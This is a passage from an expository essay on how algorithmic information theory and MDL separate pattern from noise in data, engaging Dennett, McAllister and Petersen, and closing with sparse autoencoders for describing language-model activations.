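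A model on the sufficiency line gives a two-part description about as short as the shortest program. The simplest such model is the minimal sufficient statistic. A simpler model misses some regularity, and the extra detail in a more complex one is only noise. The minimal sufficient statistic has nearly the same role as Petersen's proper explanation, except that he allows any program as the pattern, not just one that lists a finite set.

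### Curves for three strings

The table gives the height of the curve, to the nearest thousand bits, for three strings of a million digits. One is a run of fair coin tosses, one is the block 0001 repeated 250,000 times, and one has two layers of structure.

| Bits allowed for the model | Coin tosses | Repeated block | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Just under 100,000 | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 |
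| 100,000 | 900,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Just under 200,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curve for the coin tosses follows the sufficiency line all the way down. Its minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all million-digit strings, so the whole string is noise. The curve for the repeated block drops to zero within 400 bits. Its minimal sufficient statistic is the set containing only the string itself, so there is no noise.

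The third string has a Kolmogorov complexity of 300,000 bits. When the model is allowed fewer than 100,000 bits, the best models only copy digits, and the total description stays at a million bits. A model of 100,000 bits reduces the total to 600,000. Larger models again only copy digits, and the total stays there until a model of 200,000 bits reduces it to 300,000. This second model is the minimal sufficient statistic, and it leaves 100,000 bits of noise.

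### The best model at each level

A small set may be a poor model of x, because x might be an untypical member of it. For example, the 10,000-digit string that repeats 0001 belongs to the set of strings with 2,500 1s, and specifying its position in that set takes 8,106 bits. But a program of fewer than 400 bits prints the string, so its position can be compressed by at least 7,700 bits. The number of bits that compression can save, log|S| − K(x|S), is the randomness deficiency of x in S. If it is close to zero, no simple property distinguishes x from most other members of the set.

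Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the smallest set at each complexity level is also one in which x is as typical as that level permits. The remaining deficiency is the height of the curve above the sufficiency line:

β_x(a) = h_x(a) + a − K(x).

For the two-layer string, the 100,000-bit model leaves a position that takes 500,000 bits to specify, and 300,000 of those bits are regularity the model does not capture. These results hold to within terms proportional to log n, where n is the length of the string. They apply to each individual string, not just on average, even if the true source of the data is not among the models.

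This meets part of McAllister's demand about preset tolerances. An investigator can fix the complexity of the pattern or the number of bits of noise, and the data then determine the best possible fit. More than one set may achieve that fit, although the number of such sets grows no faster than a power of n. Dennett's two interpretations of Ella could be such a tie.

The curve also limits how well x can be predicted. Suppose someone predicts the digits of x one at a time and loses −log₂ p bits on each, where p is the probability they gave to the digit that occurred. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the smallest possible total loss for a prediction method of complexity a is h_x(a), again to within log n terms. If Jones's bars and Brown's progression are each the best predictor of their complexity, they are two points on one curve, and the difference in height between them is the number of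 bits of loss that Brown's extra complexity saves.

Recoding the data makes little difference to its curve if the recoding is a computable one-to-one mapping from the set of all strings onto itself, such as swapping 0s and 1s. But replacing x with its shortest program destroys the structure, because that program is incompressible and its curve looks like the one for coin tosses.

Almost every shape that meets the limits above occurs. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that for any curve that starts no higher than n, falls by at least one bit for each added bit of complexity, and reaches zero at some complexity k, some string of length n has a structure function close to it. Compression theory therefore does not imply that every dataset has one natural noise level, or that every dataset has several.

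Like Kolmogorov complexity, the curve is uncomputable, but a search can approach it from above. The search runs all programs of the permitted length in turns and keeps the set that gives the shortest description so far. It eventually settles on a best model, but there is no general way to tell when. The randomness deficiency is even harder to find, because no computation can approach it steadily from above or below. A scientist could therefore reach the best model for a given complexity without knowing how much regularity it misses.

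### Levels that the data single out

*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) uses sharp drops in the structure function to define emergence, the appearance of properties in a large system that its parts don't have by themselves. It calls the model at each drop a minimal partial model, and says that data show emergence if they have several such models.

Unlike the models at the drops, the models between them are called index models, because each adds some digits of the position, or index, to an earlier model. In the two-layer string, an investigator who allows 150,000 bits gets the 100,000-bit model plus 50,000 digits of detail. Any allowance from 100,000 to just under 200,000 bits gives the same underlying model. The investigator still decides how much complexity to accept, but the data determine the allowances at which the underlying model changes.

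A string like this is the clearest case of one dataset with several distinguished descriptions. It is a counterexample to McAllister's claim that nothing in the data favours one nonzero noise limit over another. It also supports Dennett's view that a simpler pattern can be worth using even when a better one exists. MDL would still choose the 200,000-bit model, because its total description is half as long.

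Bédard and Bergeron prove that the height of each drop equals the reduction in randomness deficiency. The two drops in the example remove 400,000 and 300,000 bits of unexplained regularity. They also prove that a program can compute each minimal partial model from the data and only about log n extra bits, so almost all the information in the model is about the data.

A smooth curve has no such levels. Another string of a million digits might have a curve on which the noise falls by two bits for every bit added to the model, from a million bits with no model to zero with a model of 500,000 bits. The total description length shrinks steadily, and no model is much better than a slightly simpler one. An investigator who tolerates 400,000 bits of noise gets a model of 300,000 bits, and one who tolerates 390,000 gets a model of 305,000. McAllister is right that any noise limit for this string is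 a convention, unless the investigator wants the shortest total, which requires a limit of zero.

The formal definition of emergence does not exclude this string. Bédard and Bergeron count a new model whenever the total has fallen by more than a small threshold, of order log n, since the last model. If the threshold is 20 bits, the smooth curve has about 25,000 minimal partial models, and a different threshold would put them in different places. The number of drops is therefore informative only if the drops are much larger than the threshold.

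Bédard and Bergeron's main example is a simulated gas. Particles move in straight lines on a square grid, bounce off the walls and pass through one another, and the data record how many are at each site at each step. With a grid of 100 by 100 sites, 1,000 particles and 1,000 steps, the record has 11 million digits. A model that gives the rules and these three numbers leaves only the starting positions and directions to be specified, which takes at most 15,300 bits. A pseudorandom number generator produced these starting conditions, so a more complex model that includes the generator leaves only its seed, perhaps 64 bits. Bédard and Bergeron expect a drop at each of these models.

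### A short model that fits almost everything

The full structure function may not have either drop. Suppose a program of k bits, nearly the shortest for x, finishes within t steps, where t is easy to state, such as a trillion. Let S contain every string that some program of at most k bits prints within t steps. A short program can list S by running every candidate for t steps. The list has fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ members, so the position of x takes about k bits, and the list program and position together are hardly longer than the shortest program for x. The curve therefore reaches the sufficiency line almost at once, with a model that contains no information about x except the length and running time of its program.

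This set is a version of the interpreter that caused trouble for Petersen's definition, but the time limit makes it qualify as a finite-set model. If the complete program for the gas takes 5,000 bits, specifying the data's position in this set takes about 5,000 bits, compared with up to 15,300 under the rules of the gas. The set may also take no more bits to state than those rules do, in which case the gas model is not the best at any level.

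Widely separated drops therefore occur only in strings whose short programs all run so long that even stating a time limit takes many bits. The two-layer string in the table must be one of these. Bédard and Bergeron report a related theorem by Müller and Szkoła, that strings with high effective complexity must have great logical depth. Measurements are unlikely to be that deep, so for ordinary data the levels appear only when someone restricts the models to a narrower class.

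In the temperature example, the only permitted patterns are the two waves and the warming. With no bits for extra parameters, the readings take about 731,100 bits. With 16.4 bits for parameters, the best choice is the yearly wave, which reduces the readings to 627,300 bits. With 32.8 bits, the best choice is both waves, which reduce the readings to 558,000 bits, and with 41.0 bits it is all three patterns, which reduce them to 557,900. The two waves account for nearly all of the improvement.

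The daily wave by itself never appears on this curve because it takes as many bits as the yearly wave but saves only about a twelfth as much. A scientist who studies only the daily cycle is not using the best description at any level of complexity, so she must have chosen her description because that cycle interests her. The general theorems cannot separate these levels, because the record is about 788,400 bits long and log n is therefore about 20 bits, more than it takes to describe a whole wave.

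### Allowing a fixed amount of error

The structure function measures noise by the number of strings that fit a model. People more often set a tolerance as an amount of error, such as 2 degrees or 10% of the dots. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory deals with tolerances of this kind. It starts with a random source and a distortion measure, which assigns a number to the mismatch between the data and an approximation. The rate-distortion curve gives the fewest bits per symbol that keep the average distortion within a given limit. For independent Gaussian readings with variance σ² and an average squared error of at most D, it is

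R(D) = (1/2) log₂(σ²/D).

The formula gives 0 bits when D equals σ², because the sender can then report the average every time. Halving the permitted squared error adds half a bit per reading.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, define a curve for a single string, without assuming a random source. If d(x, y) is the distortion between the data x and an approximation y, the curve is

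r_x(δ) = min{K(y) : d(x, y) ≤ δ}.

The curve gives the length of the shortest program for any approximation within the tolerance δ. For the temperature record, the three patterns reduce the average squared error from 62.005 to 4, and their parameters take only 41 bits. Halving the error from 4 to 2 takes about 43,800 more bits, and so does halving it again to 1. The curve bends sharply at 4, where the approximation starts to copy noise. Between 12 and 4, it is almost flat by comparison, so people with quite different tolerances would use the same two waves.

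Such flat stretches can occur at much higher complexities too. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe a string whose curve is nearly level as the tolerance, the share of digits allowed to be wrong, falls from one third to one sixth. If the string has a million digits, its shortest approximation is about 82,000 bits at either tolerance, so halving the allowed errors adds almost no bits. A run of a million coin tosses has no such stretch, and the same change raises the length from 82,000 bits to 350,000.

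A smooth Shannon curve is not evidence that a particular dataset lacks sharp levels. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that, for suitable sources, Shannon's curve is close to the average of the individual strings' curves, weighted by each string's probability. A few strings with sharp levels hardly affect that average.

### Removing noise from a picture

If someone alters a simple picture at random, the shortest description within the right tolerance should be close to the original picture. The random changes take many bits to copy, so a short description leaves them out. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove a version of this for Kolmogorov complexity. With high probability, the part left out is indistinguishable from the same amount of random noise.

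De Rooij and Vitányi tested the method in practice in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*. They drew a cross on a grid of 64 by 64 black or white pixels, then flipped 377 of the 4,096 pixels. They used a picture's compressed size in place of its Kolmogorov complexity. They searched for good approximations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate pictures and drops the worse ones.

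The noisy picture compressed to 3,179 bits. An approximation of only 260 bits differed from the original cross in just 3 pixels. As the approximations grew, their mismatch with the noisy picture fell quickly up to about that length and much more slowly after it. The longer approximations also differed more from the original cross, because they began to include the noise. For comparison, de Rooij and Vitányi tried a simple filter that reverses any pixel that differs from at least five of its eight neighbours. It left 40 wrong pixels, nearly all along the edges of the cross.

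The original cross was needed to count the errors, but not to choose the approximation. Each candidate's total was the number of bits needed to describe the picture, the number of pixels where it differed from the noisy picture, and the positions of those pixels. This total was smallest for the same 260-bit picture. After the choice to measure error by counting wrong pixels, the noisy picture was enough to find the noise level, as MDL's defenders would expect.

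That total is about 2,080 bits, much less than the 3,179 for compressing the noisy picture directly. In theory, a two-part description cannot be noticeably shorter than the best description of the whole. The discrepancy arises because the compressor used 2,736 bits on the noise alone, although 1,810 are enough to identify any 377 of 4,096 pixels. This inefficiency does not affect the result for the cross, but it means the measured curve only roughly approximates the theoretical one.

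A harder test used a small greyscale picture of a mouse with Gaussian noise added to each pixel. This time, the picture with the shortest total description was simpler than the most accurate one. The part it discarded still contained visible lighter and darker patches, which de Rooij and Vitányi attribute to their compressor. With a clean picture of the mouse, the only approximation on the sufficiency line was the picture itself. The shortest approximations showed only areas of light and dark, and longer ones added the oval of the body, then the eyes and paws. Each was reasonable for its length, but the method did not identify any of them as the pattern.

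De Rooij and Vitányi also corrupted a passage from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with 68 random character changes. They gave the compressor the rest of the first two chapters so that it could encode similar English in fewer bits. The version with the shortest total description length had 46 errors. One corrupted word, "JeaFned", became "yearned" instead of Wilde's "learned", because the compressor could not determine which of the two English words belonged in the sentence.

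### Different measures of error

The experiment on Wilde's text counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Counting mismatched positions, as with the cross, would have worked badly. If an approximation left out just one letter near the beginning, everything after it would shift, and almost every later character would count as wrong even though a single insertion would correct the text.

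Even the best single number for a set of readings depends on how error is measured. Suppose 900 readings are 10 °C and 100 are 20 °C. Choosing 11 °C minimizes the average squared error, 10 °C minimizes the average absolute error, and 15 °C minimizes the largest error.

The best single wave for describing the temperature record depends on how error is measured. The yearly wave gives the lowest ordinary squared error. But someone interested in how the temperature changes within a day can subtract each day's average from both the data and the approximation before calculating the squared error. By this measure, the daily wave reduces the average error from 11.8 to 3.8, while the yearly wave reduces it by only about 0.001. This makes the daily wave the best pattern of its size, although it was never the best at any level on the earlier curve.

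Vereshchagin and Vitányi say that choosing a distortion measure usually means choosing which aspects of the data are relevant. In compressed music, for example, a suitable measure hardly penalises the loss of frequencies that nobody can hear. Their theorems apply to a wide range of measures, each of which allows a similar family of curves. But the curve for a particular string can bend sharply under one measure and not under another.

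This supports McAllister's view that the investigator's interests affect which pattern is best. But it doesn't make all patterns equally good, because once someone has fixed the measure and the tolerance, most patterns are far worse than the best. A single number for the noise tolerance also doesn't specify what to subtract before calculating the error, so two people who both accept an average squared error of 4 may want different patterns.

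### Whether coarse descriptions are parts of fine ones

Petersen's answer to McAllister works most simply if a coarse description is always part of a finer one. Information theorists have studied a similar question for random sources. A sender first transmits the shortest possible description at a coarse accuracy, then adds bits to reach a finer accuracy. The source is successively refinable if the combined message never has to be longer than the best one designed for the finer accuracy from the start.

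Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, proved that the best coarse description can be refined into the best fine one exactly when the two form a Markov chain with the data. This means that someone with the fine description could produce the coarse one without looking at the data again, though they might need to make some random choices. *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) credits V. Koshelev with an earlier condition that guarantees refinability. Equitz and Cover added the proof that their condition is necessary.

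A Gaussian source with squared error meets the condition. For example, the noise in the temperature record has a variance of 4. Describing it with an average squared error of 2 takes half a bit per reading. The remaining error is also Gaussian, with a variance of 2, and is independent of the coarse description. Reducing the error to 1 takes another half a bit. The total is one bit per reading, the same as the formula gives for going directly from 4 to 1.

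The noise therefore has coarse and fine descriptions that nest perfectly, but its curve is smooth, with no feature that distinguishes any one of them. This means that nesting alone does not show that a description has captured a pattern.

Equitz and Cover also showed that the condition holds for any source with a finite alphabet if distortion is the share of wrong symbols. (Like the other results here, this assumes the source produces each symbol independently.) But they found a symmetric source for which the condition fails under absolute error. According to *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015), it also fails under squared error for symmetric mixtures of Gaussians, in which each reading comes from one of two bell curves on opposite sides of zero.

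A simpler problem shows how nesting can fail. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a sender can report only which of several intervals contains the number. With two intervals, the best division is at 1/2. With three, the best divisions are at 1/3 and 2/3. A receiver who learns that the number is in the middle third still does not know which half it is in, so the best three-interval report does not include the information in the best two-interval report. If the sender keeps the division at 1/2 and splits one half in two, the average squared error is 41% larger than with equal thirds. Equitz and Cover's theorem concerns long sequences, where the sender can encode many numbers together, but their counterexample shows that nesting can still fail in that setting.

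Building a fine description by adding to a coarse one may lose little efficiency. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) reports a proof that all sources are nearly successively refinable. Whether descriptions nest without loss also depends on how error is measured. Under logarithmic loss, the receiver gets a probability for each possible symbol, and the error is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability given to the symbol that occurs. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) shows that every source of independent symbols from a finite alphabet is successively refinable under this measure. MDL measures what a hypothesis leaves unexplained in the same way, so for these sources a coarse description never conflicts with a fine one when both observers count noise in bits.

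Conflicts are more likely if people care about different aspects of the data. In *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*, Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues consider sources that produce two numbers at a time, with a separate error limit for each. Even when both numbers are Gaussian, they find that refinement takes extra bits for some combinations of limits, which never happens with a single Gaussian number. For example, if a weather station records temperature and pressure together, one person might need accurate temperatures and only rough pressures, while another needs both to be accurate. The shortest description for the first person may then not be part of the shortest one for the second.

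Petersen's definition still applies in these cases because it requires only that a partial explanation provide some information about the best description, which is a weaker condition than nesting. In the interval example, knowing that a number is in the lower half rules out the top third and makes the bottom third twice as likely as the middle one. The two reports overlap, but neither contains the other. People with different tolerances may therefore be learning about the same best description without each having a separate piece of it.

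## What besides the data decides which description wins

People who agree on how much error to accept and how to measure it can still disagree about which description of a dataset is shortest. The answer may depend on the description language, the number of readings, the hypotheses considered and the computing time available. Such disagreement supports pluralists like Dennett and McAllister only if more evidence would not resolve it.

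### The language

The theorem of Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant C such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C

for every string x. To prove this, someone writes an interpreter in A for programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x. K_A(x) therefore exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever x is. An interpreter written in B gives the same result in the other direction.

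The theorem also limits how much a change of language can affect the choice between hypotheses. The total K(H) + K(D|H) is the sum of two lengths, so changing the language alters the total by at most 2C and the gap between two hypotheses by at most 4C. A hypothesis that wins by more than 4C in one language therefore wins in the other.

With little data, the choice of description language can decide which hypothesis wins. Suppose a thermometer takes hourly readings of a temperature that follows a daily sine wave, swinging 4 degrees either side of the average, with independent noise of variance 4. One hypothesis is a sine wave, and the other is a square wave, with one temperature by day and another by night. Both have two parameters, but the square wave leaves a variance of about 5.5, so the sine wave saves 0.23 bits per reading. In a language with a built-in sine function, the sine wave wins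 from the start. In a language where a sine wave takes 40 more bits to define than a square wave, the square wave wins over three days, because the sine wave saves only 17 bits on 72 readings. The sine wave moves ahead after about a week, and over ten years it saves about 20,300 bits, far more than the extra 40 needed to define it.

If a week of readings would settle a disagreement, it shows only a lack of evidence. But if two hypotheses always predict equally well, the gap between them never grows, and the choice of description language could determine which one wins however long the record is. Dennett's two interpretations of Ella might be such a pair. Vitányi and Li call ideal MDL "code-independent", but they also say that the shortest description length is unique only asymptotically. Even a unique shortest length does not guarantee a unique winner.

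The constant can also be enormous. In one contrived language, the command 0 prints the whole ten-year temperature record, and 1 followed by an ordinary program runs that program. This language can describe any dataset, so it meets Dennett's demand for a general system, and it makes ordinary programs only one bit longer. Yet it describes the record in one bit, with no noise. The theorem still holds, because C for this language and an ordinary one is around 558,000 bits. The one-bit description is not evidence of a pattern, because nobody could have designed the language before seeing the readings. Investigators can avoid this problem by choosing a language in advance.

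### The number of readings

If only 3,650 of the 87,600 readings in the artificial temperature record are kept, from hours chosen at random over the ten years, both cycles are still easy to detect. Describing them saves about 7,200 bits and takes 24 bits of parameters. The warming of 0.245 °C is no longer worth including. Once the description has both cycles, adding the warming lowers the leftover variance from 4.005 to 4.000, which saves (n/2) log₂(4.005/4.000) bits on n readings, while its parameter takes (1/2) log₂ n bits. With 3,650 readings, it saves about 3.3 bits and takes 5.9, whereas with all 87,600 it saves about 79 bits and takes 8.2.

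| Readings | Bits the warming saves | Bits for its parameter | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,650 | 3.3 | 5.9 | −2.6 |
| 7,100 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 18.0 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| 87,600 | 79.0 | 8.2 | 70.8 |

Including the warming saves bits in proportion to the number of readings, while the bits needed to describe the warming grow only with the logarithm of that number. MDL therefore favors a description without the warming for the thinned record and one with it for the full record. The preference switches at about 7,100 readings.

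These figures are for a typical sample. In about 23% of thinned records, chance would make the trend look strong enough for MDL to keep it. With the full record, the probability that chance would hide the trend is less than one in a billion.

Other choices also matter more when there are few readings. The description with warming is 2.6 bits longer than the one without, which corresponds to odds of only about 6 to 1 against the warming. A sender who expects trends of around 1 °C per decade can encode the parameter in only 3.1 bits, which makes the two descriptions almost equally long. The Akaike criterion adds only 1.44 bits for the parameter, so it would favor the description with warming.

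None of this supports the pluralists. The warming has the same cause and size in both records, and the full record contains every reading in the thinned one, so anyone who has both should rely on the full one. Leaving out the warming means that 3,650 readings are too few to justify another parameter, not that the climate was stable. The difference between the records does matter for Petersen's definition, because the proper explanation of the full record includes the warming and that of the thinned record may not. This is a reason to apply his definition to all the available data, as he intends.

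### When every hypothesis is wrong

More data may not help if none of the candidate hypotheses is true, which is called misspecification. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that a common form of two-part MDL can then keep choosing a poor hypothesis no matter how much data there is.

Their proof concerns classifiers, which are rules for predicting an object's label from its features. The label and the features are each 0 or 1. Each object has an endless list of features, and each classifier predicts that the label equals one particular feature. The following version uses round numbers.

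- One good classifier is wrong about 20% of objects.
- All the others are wrong about 35%. They are always right about the 30% of objects that are easy, and no better than a coin toss on the rest.
- In a sample of 100,000 objects, the good classifier makes about 20,000 errors, and it takes about 72,200 bits to say where they are.
- About 70,000 objects are hard. A poor classifier has a chance of 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ of getting them all right, but the list is endless, so one that does so should appear somewhere around the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ places.
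- Stating its place takes about 70,000 bits, and it leaves no errors to list.

The lucky classifier gives the shorter message, so MDL chooses it, although it will be wrong about 35% of new objects. A larger sample widens the gap between the two messages, because both grow in proportion to its size. Grünwald and Langford show that the chosen classifier's error rate can exceed the best classifier's by almost 16.1 percentage points. Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the classifiers, can do just as badly.

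The failure occurs because every hypothesis assumes that a classifier's errors are unrelated to the features. But nearly all the features agree on the easy objects, so they show which objects are easy. A better rule would check fifty of the other features, use their shared value if they agree, and otherwise use the good classifier. This rule is wrong about 14% of objects. Its message takes about 50,500 bits, so MDL would choose it if it were on the list of hypotheses.

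The example therefore shows that the shortest description on a limited list can predict new cases poorly, not that one dataset has two equally good descriptions. Extending the list is not always practical, since investigators often do not know how the noise arises. Grünwald and Langford add that allowing every mixture of the original hypotheses may not help, because the mixture that compresses best can classify worse than the best single classifier.

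The result also depends on the code for hypotheses. If naming the classifier in place k takes about 2 log₂ k bits instead of log₂ k, their argument gives a gap of at most about 2 percentage points. When the true hypothesis is on the list, almost any code eventually leads to it, but here the choice of code matters even with unlimited data. The theorem about languages doesn't rule this out, because the difference in length between these two codes grows without limit as k increases.

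Grünwald and Langford also describe a rule that avoids the failure. It adds a classifier's observed error rate to

√((ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m),

where P is the classifier's prior probability and m is the size of the sample, and it chooses the classifier with the lowest score. If the good classifier has a prior probability of 1/2, it scores about 0.21 in the example, while the lucky one scores about 0.49. This rule still penalises long descriptions, but it weighs them against errors instead of against the bits needed to list the errors.

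### Points that fit too well

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that the same problem can affect ordinary curve fitting. In one experiment, the correct curve is a flat line at zero, and the hypotheses are polynomials of degree up to 50 with Gaussian noise of constant size. A coin toss decides whether each point is noisy or lies exactly at (0, 0). Because the noise is not constant, every hypothesis is wrong, although one contains the correct curve.

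Grünwald and van Ommen applied standard Bayesian averaging to 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0) and the rest noisy. It produced a curve that followed the noise and predicted badly, even though the points at (0, 0) lie on the correct curve and ought to be harmless. It did well when trained only on the noisy points.

In the main experiments, the correct answer used four of the 50 or 100 predictors. The standard method worked very well when the noise was constant. When half the points were exactly zero, it favoured hypotheses with too many predictors. Enough data corrected this, but the method needed far more data with 100 predictors than with 50. The Akaike criterion and cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting, also had serious problems.

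Grünwald and van Ommen repair the method by raising the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power η between 0 and 1. In terms of description length, this replaces L(H) + L(D|H) with

L(H) + η L(D|H).

Their procedure, SafeBayes, tries values of η from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it predicts every point from the earlier ones and adds up the losses. One version scores hypotheses drawn at random according to their current probabilities, instead of scoring the average of their predictions. In the experiment with 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4, so a more complex polynomial had to save about 2.5 bits on the data for each extra bit in its description. SafeBayes predicted much better than the standard method when the hypotheses were wrong, and hardly worse when one was right.

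The standard method still worked for compression. An average of many wrong hypotheses can encode the data in fewer bits than the best single one, because the average behaves differently from any hypothesis in it. Grünwald and van Ommen say that someone who cares only about code length can keep using the standard method, but someone who wants a small squared error needs the repair.

This gives the pluralists some support. When every hypothesis is wrong, the one that compresses the data best may not be the best for another purpose, and more data of the same kind may not remove the difference. But a hypothesis that allowed for exact points at (0, 0) would do well for both purposes, so the conflict arises because the list of hypotheses doesn't include one. Grünwald and van Ommen designed their data to cause problems, and they say that further study is needed to find out whether the same thing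 happens with real data.

### Computing time

A list of every possible program would include every computable hypothesis, but nobody could search it. Even a short description may never be found if the search takes too long.

A pseudorandom generator can produce a string of a million binary digits from a 128-bit seed, or starting value. If the generator takes 2,000 bits to describe, a description of 2,128 bits reproduces the whole string, with no noise. An observer who knows the generator but not the seed could try every possible seed, but at a trillion seeds per second this would take up to about 10¹⁹ years. In practice, the observer has to treat all million digits as noise.

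Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this limit into the two-part code. They consider a random source X that produces strings of n digits. A permitted program P must be able to calculate the probability of any such string, and to produce random samples, within T(n) steps. Let P* be the permitted program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over strings from the source. If there is a tie, the shortest program wins. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the source (from "epistemic complexity"), and the other term is its time-bounded entropy. They correspond to the pattern and the noise for an observer with that much computing time.

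Finzi and colleagues prove that if the permitted time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy of almost n, its length in bits, and almost constant epiplexity, so it is nearly all noise. Secure generators are widely believed to exist, but nobody has proved it.

The definition refers to a source because applying it to a single string would give a different answer. A short, fast program can produce a single string if the right seed is built in, so a time limit alone would not make that string look random. Averaging over all seeds prevents the program from relying on one built-in seed.

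The observer in this example already has enough data. A million digits almost certainly fit only one 128-bit seed, and more digits would not make that seed easier to find. If someone revealed the seed, the observer would no longer have to treat the digits as noise.

Limited computing time can also make the order of a description matter. A receiver who has been given two 1,000-bit prime numbers can multiply them, so their product takes no more bits to describe. The product also determines the primes, but a receiver who is given it first and cannot factorise it needs about 1,000 more bits for one of them. Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained neural networks to predict records of chess games. Given enough computing, the networks learned more pattern when the final position came before the moves, but also treated more of the record as noise.

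### A simple rule that looks complicated

Finzi and colleagues also tested networks on cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits. The networks took a row of 64 cells as input and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

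Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by measuring how much information a network absorbed in training. A simple estimate counts the extra bits the network uses to encode its examples before it reaches its final accuracy. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the number of bits used in training depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples. Finzi and colleagues do not consider the simple estimate rigorous, for two other reasons. It is the difference between two upper bounds, which need not be an upper bound itself, and it does not guarantee that a program of that length would run within the time limit. Their stricter method counts the bits needed to train a second network to imitate the first.

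Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the result, so both the pattern and the noise were small. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the whole result counted as noise. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and absorbed much more information. An ordinary program can calculate the result exactly under any of the three rules with only 3,072 cell updates, so whether the result under rule 30 counts as noise depends on the method used to predict it.

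In another experiment, the networks had to predict the row after 64 steps of rule 54. Some predicted it directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With little computing, the direct networks gave the shorter total description. Their epiplexity rose with more computing. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning about gliders, small shapes that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide.

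Above a certain amount of compute, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly gave the shorter description. The total length and the epiplexity both fell sharply, probably because these networks had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Writing out only every eighth, sixteenth or thirty-second row gave no advantage.

This is better evidence for pluralism than a change of language or a thinned record, because the data and the measure of length stayed the same while the winner changed from a complicated pattern to a simple one as computing increased. It supports Dennett's view that Jones can reasonably prefer a pattern that takes less effort to use. It supports McAllister's view much less, because at each level of computing some patterns still describe the data better than others.

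Everything about the gliders follows from the rule, so they do not contradict it. Knowing how they behave could also count as a partial explanation in Petersen's sense, because it would reduce the number of bits needed to state the rule. But the rule takes only 8 bits, so a catalogue of gliders scores low on his measure, however useful it is to someone who cannot run the rule for long enough.

Finzi and colleagues suggest that natural data may be similar. A much shorter program might reproduce them by simulating the basic laws of physics, but would probably need more computing than any physical observer could have. Petersen expects those laws to be the proper explanation of all the data. Even if they are, people who want to predict tomorrow's temperature will still need longer descriptions that they can run.

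## Short descriptions of a network's activations

A trained neural network can also be the thing that someone wants to describe briefly. A network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets the weights so that the calculation gives good answers on a set of examples. "The data" can then mean at least four things:

- the training set;
- the weights;
- the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to an output;
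- the behaviour, meaning which output follows from each input.

A short description of a network's training data, behaviour or weights may give little information about the other two. In Finzi and colleagues' experiments with cellular automata, a short rule and the starting rows determined each training set. Rule 15 also describes the behaviour of the networks that learned it, but rule 30 doesn't describe the behaviour of the networks that failed to learn it. Neither rule is enough to work out the weights, because they also depend on their random initial values.

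Networks with the same outputs can have different activations. A network that adds two-digit numbers, for example, might carry digits, as people do on paper, or look up stored answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, prefer to describe the weights, because these do the computing, but many of the experiments on rival descriptions concern activations.

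### The dictionary and its error

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Between layers, it represents each token by 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. Each entry is also a list of 768 numbers, so it gives a direction in 768-dimensional space. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry and try to identify what it stands for, such as Albert Einstein or the phrase "make sure".

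The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h and gives every dictionary entry a coefficient, nearly always zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by its coefficient and adds the results (and a constant) to get an approximation ĥ. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, S(z) is a penalty that grows with the number or size of the nonzero coefficients in the list z, and λ sets its weight. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

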